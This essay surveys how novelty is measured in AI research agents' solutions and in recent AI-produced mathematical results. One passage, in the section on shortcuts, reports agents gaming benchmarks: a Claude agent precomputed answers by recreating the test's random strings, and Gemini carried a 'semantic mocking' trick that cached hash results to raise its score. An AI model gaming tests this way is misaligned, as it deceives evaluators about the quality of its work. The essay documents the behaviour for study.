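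Bhushan and colleagues checked the within-run judge against people, but they report no such check for the judge that compared agents with medallists. GPT-5 is also an old model by now. On a benchmark described below, the best model tested in 2026 was about 19 times as efficient with its experiments as GPT-5, so the finding that agents are novel but weak may be out of date about their weakness.

### Scoring novelty and gain separately

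Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, deal with the problem of novel but useless solutions by reporting two numbers. For a solution s,

gain: G(s) = score of s − best score of any known solution

novelty: N(s) = distance from s to the nearest known solution, or 0 if s breaks the rules of the task

A model judge supplies the distances. Suppose the known solutions score 80 and 85, and a new valid solution scores 83 and lies at distances 70 and 40 from them. Its gain is −2 and its novelty is 40. Zhang and colleagues call a solution a breakthrough if both numbers are high, a performance innovation if only the gain is high, and a conceptual innovation if it is very different from the known solutions and about as good as the best one. A solution that is different but much worse counts as unsuccessful exploration, and most of the GPT-5 runs on Kaggle would probably fall into this category.

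Zhang and colleagues applied this to 18 tasks from engineering competitions and classic optimisation problems, where human solutions could still be improved. The agents scored well below the best human results. Some of their approaches were quite novel but too fragile to produce better scores.

Like an archive score, this novelty score depends on the reference set. Adding a third known solution at distance 10 to the example above would lower the score from 40 to 10. According to Bhushan and colleagues, InnoGym has one to seven known solutions per task, so its novelty scores are probably too high. If a problem has no known solution, anything that works gets an infinite novelty score, even a textbook method that nobody had tried on it. Zhang and colleagues exclude such problems from their main benchmark.

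### Tuned, composed, modified or invented

Another approach is to break a solution into its components and trace where each came from. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with submissions to eight unpublished AI development tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run had 40 hours of computing on a single GPU. Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks under the same conditions.

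They sorted submissions into four classes:

- Tuned: follows an existing recipe, with adjusted settings.
- Composed: combines several published components in a way that the literature doesn't contain, using each one essentially as published.
- Modified: changes the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- Invented: contains at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

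Composed is recombination in the strict sense, and the last two classes go beyond it.

Claude Fable 5.0 assigned the labels, with web access and up to 100 steps per submission to search for earlier work. It reviewed 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, spread evenly over each model's weak, middling and strong runs, and labelled none of them invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then had about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful tenth of runs labelled too, in case the models had tried an original idea and dropped it, but none of those was labelled invented either.

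The other classes did shift as performance improved. Jaffe and Sherburn measure performance by a compute multiplier, which is 2 if a model needs half the computing time the best expert needed for the same result. Most submissions were tuned below a multiplier of 0.5 and composed above it. Modified submissions were rare in models released before GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any model. Stronger models seem to rely less on existing recipes, replacing them mainly with new combinations.

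The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none were inventions either. This is the most useful comparison in any of the audits because it suggests what the tasks call for. Without it, the models' lack of inventions might have looked like a failing specific to AI.

The human sample is small, though. If a group invents something in a fraction p of its submissions, the chance of seeing no inventions in n independent submissions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With about two dozen human submissions, that chance drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 12%. With 540 model submissions, the threshold is about 0.6%, or somewhat higher in practice because submissions from the same model resemble each other. The experts could therefore invent ten times as often as the models and still show no inventions in a sample this small.

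A count of zero is also weak evidence unless the labeller would recognise an invention. A labeller with a search engine and 100 steps can nearly always find something similar, and almost any component breaks down into older ones if described in enough detail, as the patent codes showed. One could test the labeller by mixing in disguised inventions from past papers and limiting each search to what existed before that invention. If the labeller called those "invented", the count of zero would be much stronger evidence.

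So far, the models have not needed to invent methods to overtake human experts. They have become better at choosing and combining known methods, which is mostly what the experts were doing too. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this progress to tuning and moderately difficult adaptation, and warn that it may slow if further gains require novel ideas.

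### Three novel approaches and sixteen shortcuts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found a few novel solutions by using a more lenient definition. They gave seven models 36 tasks in training models, speeding up software, programming graphics processors and solving puzzles, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers analysed the best attempt, for a total of 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories using the code changes and the agent's notes, and people reviewed every solution it called novel.

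A solution passed the novelty test only if a competent practitioner would not recognise its core idea as a known technique for that task. A technique borrowed from a distant field could pass, even if it was old there, but a clever implementation of a standard technique or a combination of many standard techniques could not. In one such combination, an agent sped up a search engine with the textbook method, a table that lists the documents containing each word, and then added about a dozen known optimisations. Combinations like this made up 111 of the 252 solutions, or 44%.

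Three solutions passed:

- GLM-5.2 built a circuit that compares two numbers without any spare bits for intermediate results. It combined a gate that swaps two bits under the control of a third with a standard way of writing logical formulas.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimates how the image is moving, shifts the previous frame accordingly and corrects what is left over.
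- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored parameters. Instead of relying on the usual search for sensitive bits, it identified a handful in the layers that rescale signals inside the network, where a small change affects everything downstream.

Li and colleagues point out that none of these three successes contains a new basic technique. Each uses familiar components in a way that the standard approach to the task wouldn't suggest. They would probably count as composed or modified on the four-class scale, so they are compatible with the zero in TasteVal.

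The count of novel solutions is probably too low by its own definition. The judge was told to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and people reviewed only the solutions it called novel, so they could remove false positives but not find missed cases. Keeping only the best of three attempts also discards any original idea that scored worse than a routine one.

Sixteen solutions exploited the scoring, more than five times the number of novel solutions, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16. In one task, agents had to compute how many edits separate the two strings in each of a million pairs, as fast as possible. A Claude agent worked out how the test program generated its random strings, recreated all of them during the warm-up period, computed the answers before timing began, and then looked them up. Li and colleagues' rules exclude such tricks, however ingenious.

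Models can also carry tricks from one task to another. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task for use in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a method it called "semantic mocking". When later asked to speed up a standard hashing algorithm, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the hashing was no faster.

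How often agents take shortcuts depends partly on the tasks. In TasteVal, an auditing model flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating.

### The one new mechanism in ArchEval

*ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looked for new ideas in computer hardware. Four agents each wrote code for parts of a simulated processor in six tasks, with three levels of support per task, making 72 submissions. One submission counted as novel, meaning it did more than combine up to three known policies and tune them.

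The task was to manage a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the cache is full, a policy determines what to discard, and the usual baseline discards whatever has gone unused the longest. The GPT-5.5 agent scrambled the memory addresses, the current instruction and the position in the cache into a number for each candidate, and discarded the one with the highest number. The agent also added a preference for discarding data stored near the incoming item, and a rule that protected half of the slots in busy parts of the cache.

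This policy performed 0.91 times as well as the baseline. Choosing by the scrambled number is close to choosing at random, so the policy lost the information that makes the baseline work. The policy came from the setting with the least support, where agents couldn't run the simulator before submitting, so the agent had no way to find this out.

Even this single case is doubtful, so the result could reasonably be read as either one in 72 or none. Discarding data at random is an old policy in processor design, and what's new is mostly how the number is generated, plus the two extra rules. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that was also one of the four agents under test. Wang and colleagues call their results preliminary because they did only one run per task and setting, and they say the labels need further calibration.

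### Why the counts differ

| | What a solution is compared with | What it takes to be new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhushan and colleagues | The most similar human notebooks for the same task | Differing from all of them in some aspect | GPT-5 averages 1.42 out of 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Standard techniques for the task | A core idea from outside that set | 3 of 252 |
| Wang and colleagues | Known hardware policies | More than a mix of up to three | 1 of 72 |
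| Jaffe and Sherburn | The published literature | A component that the literature lacks | 0 of 540 |

The standard for novelty gets stricter mainly because the reference set grows, from what people tried on one task to everything published. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the numbers in the last column aren't on a single scale.

Two solutions can even rank in opposite orders by distance from human solutions and by absence of a known component. In a hypothetical competition to recognise leaf diseases, all the similar notebooks use deep neural networks, but one agent computes hand-designed features, such as colour statistics, and feeds them to a collection of decision trees. This was an ordinary way to classify images before deep learning took over. The agent's solution differs from every notebook in its algorithm and data representation, so it earns a 3 out of 4 on the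 scale of Bhushan and colleagues, but it is only "tuned" on the four-class scale.

A second agent uses the same neural network as everyone else but trains it with a regularisation method (a way to prevent overfitting) that nobody has published. Its submission gets a 1 because it differs from the notebooks in only one minor aspect. On the four-class scale, however, it counts as invented, the only submission among hundreds that does.

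So GPT-5 agents can be further from the notebooks than medallists are without inventing anything, because agents know many techniques that the participants in one competition didn't use and are worse at judging which ones have no chance of working there.

Other work from 2026 is consistent with the stricter audits. Li and colleagues cite *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* by Tang and Yang and *Heuresis* by Antoniades and colleagues for the finding that research agents stay close to earlier work or recombine it, and that original ideas remain rare even when the search explicitly aims for novelty and diversity. Whether agents narrow a field is a separate question from whether their individual ideas are new, because a thousand papers could each add a small original component and still concentrate on the same few topics.

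### How much room do these tasks leave?

The experts in TasteVal invented no new methods, even though many had recently worked at leading AI companies, so the tasks probably explain part of the result. All the audits used problems with a fixed goal, a quick numerical score and a budget of hours or days, and none of the scores rewarded originality.

Under such conditions, an invention is usually less likely to improve the result than a known technique. Suppose a known technique improves the result in one attempt out of four, and an untested invention does so in one out of fifty. The best model in TasteVal proposed about 24 experiments per run. If all 24 used known techniques, they would produce six improvements on average, compared with about 0.5 if they all tested inventions. An agent with good judgement would combine known techniques until they stopped helping, which may not happen within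 40 hours. In that case, the result would not show whether the agent could invent.

More time alone may not change this. In a preliminary test, Bhushan and colleagues extended some runs of the Qwen agent from 10 episodes to 30, and novelty within the run stayed low instead of recovering. The test is weak evidence about current systems because it used a small model in a framework that had shown little novelty from the start. InnoGym's tasks come from contests that people typically worked on for a week to a year, and there too the agents' more unusual approaches did not lead to better results. However, those agents also used models from 2025.

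A fairer test would use problems on which people have already exhausted the known techniques. It would also include a human group that sometimes invents new methods, so that a finding that the agents invented none would be informative. Machine-learning tasks rarely meet the first condition, because there is nearly always another combination of known techniques to try. Long-standing open problems in mathematics come closer, since specialists have usually tried the standard methods and recorded where they fail.

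## How can a result be shown to be new to the world?

A mathematician can prove that a theorem is true, but cannot prove in the same way that no one has recorded it before. That would require searching everything people have documented, including theses, conference talks and papers that use another name for the same idea. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They may search for an earlier version and find none, or show that the result answers a question that specialists had tried and failed to answer.

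### What a search can find

A thorough search checks the result and the method separately, since either can be new without the other. It also includes stronger results, because a theorem about odd primes is not new if someone has already published a proof of it for all odd numbers. The search has to include other fields too, where the same idea may have a different name.

A language model working from memory is bad at judging whether a result is new. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system whose agents propose research hypotheses, review them and rank them in a tournament. In one test, the system rated already published ideas 6.14 for novelty without web search and 2.38 with it. Much of the ideas' apparent novelty therefore came from the system not searching for earlier work.

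A search can also miss discoveries that nobody has published. A research group had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria in virus-like shells, come to be present in many species. Before publishing, the group gave Co-Scientist the same question. The system proposed that the shells attach to the tails of different viruses, which is what the group had found. A literature search would have returned no match for this hypothesis, even though it was already known to the group. The test is good evidence that the system didn't copy the finding from a paper, but weaker evidence of originality, because the researchers chose the question knowing that it had an interesting answer.

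### Copied ideas in new words

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. Most earlier studies had asked experts only to rate how novel such documents seemed. In the most careful of these, by Chenglei Si and colleagues in 2024, experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human-written ones.

Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using Si and colleagues' method, on 12 topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier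 papers' authors to ask whether they agreed.

The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a 4 or 5, and the earlier authors confirmed 12 of these (24%). Some of the other six were not confirmed because the earlier authors could not be reached. Five of the 12 confirmed documents were among the 14 published examples. One of these proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating how confident a language model is. An existing paper had used the same technique under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and the reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

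Only the seven documents (14%) with a confirmed 5 copied a whole method. The five with a confirmed 4 might still be new as recombinations, and Jaffe and Sherburn might have labelled some of them "composed" in their audit of research agents. Omitting credit is a fault in either case, but it is separate from novelty.

The experts knew they were looking for copying, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases the earlier authors lowered the score by two points or more. Those authors may have been biased too, since people tend to recognise their own work in other people's. More importantly, nobody examined human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do.

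Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic checks. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how often each method recognised the copying:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model searches an academic database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model relies on memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models were good at judging a match once they had the right paper, so most failures came from not finding it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies they were given. But every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, and a program that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%.

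These figures show why a search that finds no match is weak evidence of novelty. Suppose that half of 1,000 proposals are copies, and that a check catches 51.3% of the copies and never flags an original. It passes about 244 copies along with the 500 originals, so about a third of what passes is copied. Real cases are probably harder, because a system meant to produce original work may blend several papers instead of disguising one.

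### The Erdős problems that already had answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks which have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had only found known results, according to *OpenAI researcher announced GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Weil deleted the post after Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation".

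The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom, its maintainer, didn't know of a solution, not that specialists had searched the literature and agreed there was none. GPT-5 did something useful by connecting the problems with papers he had missed, but the people who wrote those papers had solved the problems.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its next big Erdős result, a model's disproof of a conjecture about 80 years old. This time, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom, with the announcement. Bloom had exposed the earlier mistake, so his endorsement is much better evidence than a label on a website.

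### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result shows that a claim of novelty can be true only under specific conditions. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and called it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

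The number 48 was not new. Shmuel Winograd had reached it in 1968 with the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right side has one more multiplication than the left, but a program can compute a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ once and reuse them, because a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs two new products, or 32 in all. The four rows and four columns need two products each, which adds 16, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

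Winograd's identity holds only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. This is true of numbers but usually not of matrices, so the identity doesn't work on a matrix of blocks. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's don't need this condition, so a program can split a huge matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, split each block again, and save multiplications at every level. For n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.807 with Strassen's method and n^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's.

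In 2022, AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

| Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Kind of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No | Ordinary |
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | Yes | Any |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No | Needs division by 2 |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Yes | Only where 1 + 1 = 0 |
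| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Complex numbers |

So AlphaEvolve's method was not the first with 48 multiplications, but it appears to be the first with 48 that works on blocks of complex numbers. Someone who searched only for the number would have found that the broader claim was false and missed the narrower one. AlphaEvolve's growth rate was not a record either, since theorists already had methods with much lower exponents, though these are too slow for matrices of practical size. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of about 2.25 is possible.

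### Questions that specialists knew were open

That proof was among 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI released together. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that the system had solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it had tried more than 3,700. At that scale, nobody can search the literature by hand for every result before publication. The strength of a solution as evidence of novelty then depends on who had been following the problem.

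Specialists had watched the Exponential Time Hypothesis very closely. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis states that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers had used it to derive many results about which problems are hard.

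In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow describes the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Apart from a smaller factor, its running time is

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent is still n at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying everything, and it falls to n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm to ever beat the methods people use in practice.

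If someone had published such an algorithm earlier, it would have undermined a whole literature built on the hypothesis, and the researchers who wrote it would almost certainly have heard. This is far stronger evidence of novelty than an empty search or a label on a list. The proof also comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the novelty doesn't rest on an error.

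Anthropic posted its own refutation soon afterwards, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The paper reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, before either company had published. Claude's discovery was therefore new to the published record when the model made it, but the other company had already published a refutation by the time Anthropic released its paper.

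The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. It concerns operators, which turn each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. A matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a common setting for quantum mechanics, also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that builds an operator with no such subspace, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?". The answer is new because no earlier solution had been accepted, and computer proof checkers have confirmed this one. The paper follows a general strategy that Per Enflo and Charles Read had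 used by the 1980s to build such operators on other kinds of space.

### How new were the methods?

A new answer may come from familiar techniques. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that when two players who share quantum entanglement play many rounds of certain games at once, their chance of winning every round falls at least polynomially with the number of rounds. Yuen left open whether it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that OpenAI's proof of the exponential result starts from the 2016 paper and overcomes the limits of that paper's strategy with tricks that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other areas of mathematics.

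*A Discovery by Accident?* makes a similar assessment of another AI proof, which draws on number theory. It concludes that every technique in the proof already existed and that the only original contribution was combining them. These are only two cases, but both fit the pattern in the audits of research agents, which found many new combinations and almost no new components.

Experts may also find that a result relies more on earlier work than its announcement suggests. In August 2026 three mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had presented ten results from its Astra model. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects their complaints, including Stephen Miller's that a result on packing spheres relied on a 2016 paper by Miller. The complaints do not mean that the results were already known. OpenAI said it would update its presentation.

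The novelty of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to judge. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. A proof is often easy to simplify once someone has shown that the result is true, and an idea can be both elementary and new, so the simpler proofs do not show that the original idea was minor. A better test would be whether the technique solves other problems that older techniques had not solved.

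In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still believes that settling P versus NP, the most famous question in the field, will require new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own", but admits to having underestimated AI before. In 2022 Fortnow thought a system that could fill in the details of a human proof was a long way off, and within five years AI models were finding the proofs themselves. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed that AI companies stop racing to solve problems and instead compete to "be the first to announce a new mathematical insight". That would test for new methods more directly, but mathematicians would have to judge the entries because proof checkers cannot test for insight.

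### Where did the Navier–Stokes proof come from?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

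The approach goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that blows up. The forces on the layers were smooth, but the combined force was not. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic collaborated privately, using several AI models, and overcame this problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's agents overcame it for the full Navier–Stokes equations.

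Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler result on August 15 but had not published it. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI started work on September 1, after hearing a rumour. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster was concerned because hardly anyone else was using smooth forcing, and because Buckmaster got no answer after asking whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions. Buckmaster also said, "I am not accusing anyone of anything", and called for an independent investigation.

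In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says the rumour was that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it realised only later whose work had started it. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It also says that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result, which needs no outside force, is a different theorem from theirs. The company first wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. But a day later, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

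The idea of using a smooth force, part of what made Buckmaster suspicious, could have come without a leak. OpenAI gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, and two of those include a smooth force. That doesn't explain the rest of the method. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's, although its Euler proof was quite different. eChai Ventures quotes Alpöge's first impression that the proof looked more like another Euler argument the two had than like the one they published.

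Similar methods could also have a common source. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Tao saw no obstacle in principle to extending the approach to Navier–Stokes. The two-month denial, if correct, covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of a project that had lasted most of a year. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the pair's drafts, but outsiders can't rule it out from the public evidence.

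The Lean version of the proof can't help with this. Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, and people then check that the statement is the one they meant to prove. Lean would accept a correct proof even if someone had copied it from a colleague. The rumour may also have had an effect that no comparison of proofs would reveal, because hearing that a problem has been solved is a reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

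### What records could settle

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts | Whether staff suggested the method | What the model had learned in training |
| Logs of searches and pages read | Which papers the agents consulted | Which papers the model remembered |
| Training data, with dates | Whether a paper or draft was included | Whether it made a difference |
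| Agents' messages | When the method first appeared, and in which group | Why the model produced it |

OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. The prompts matter because staff steered the work. They gave the Navier–Stokes agents the finished Euler proof, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. The search logs would show whether the agents had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. If they had, that would explain much of the resemblance without any private data. The messages could show whether the layered construction appeared before or after that reading, though there are 2.7 million to search.

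Anthropic has published a fuller account of one of its own results, a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. It quotes a prompt telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and reports that the first 650 ideas failed. About 60 copies of Claude then worked for a day and a half and ran 2,400 commands. Anthropic also published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result. This is useful but can't replace a log, because a model may describe a tidier route than the one it took. Yuen found the reasoning document that OpenAI supplied with its proof "interesting but opaque".

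Training data is the hardest record to inspect. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on what people type into personal Codex accounts unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. Removing names from the data would not remove the mathematics. Searching the data for matching text could find a draft copied whole, but it would probably miss an idea in different notation, as the plagiarism checkers did. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) points out that users can't tell what companies mean when they say that data is "used to improve model performance".

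Finding the drafts in the training data would not by itself show that they mattered. A direct test would be to retrain the model without them and repeat the search. This would be very expensive. Willison estimates that the output from all the problems OpenAI tried that week would cost about $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and retraining would add to that. The search would also need to be repeated several times, because a single failure could be bad luck. If the retrained model still found the proof, the drafts were not necessary, though they might still have helped the first time.
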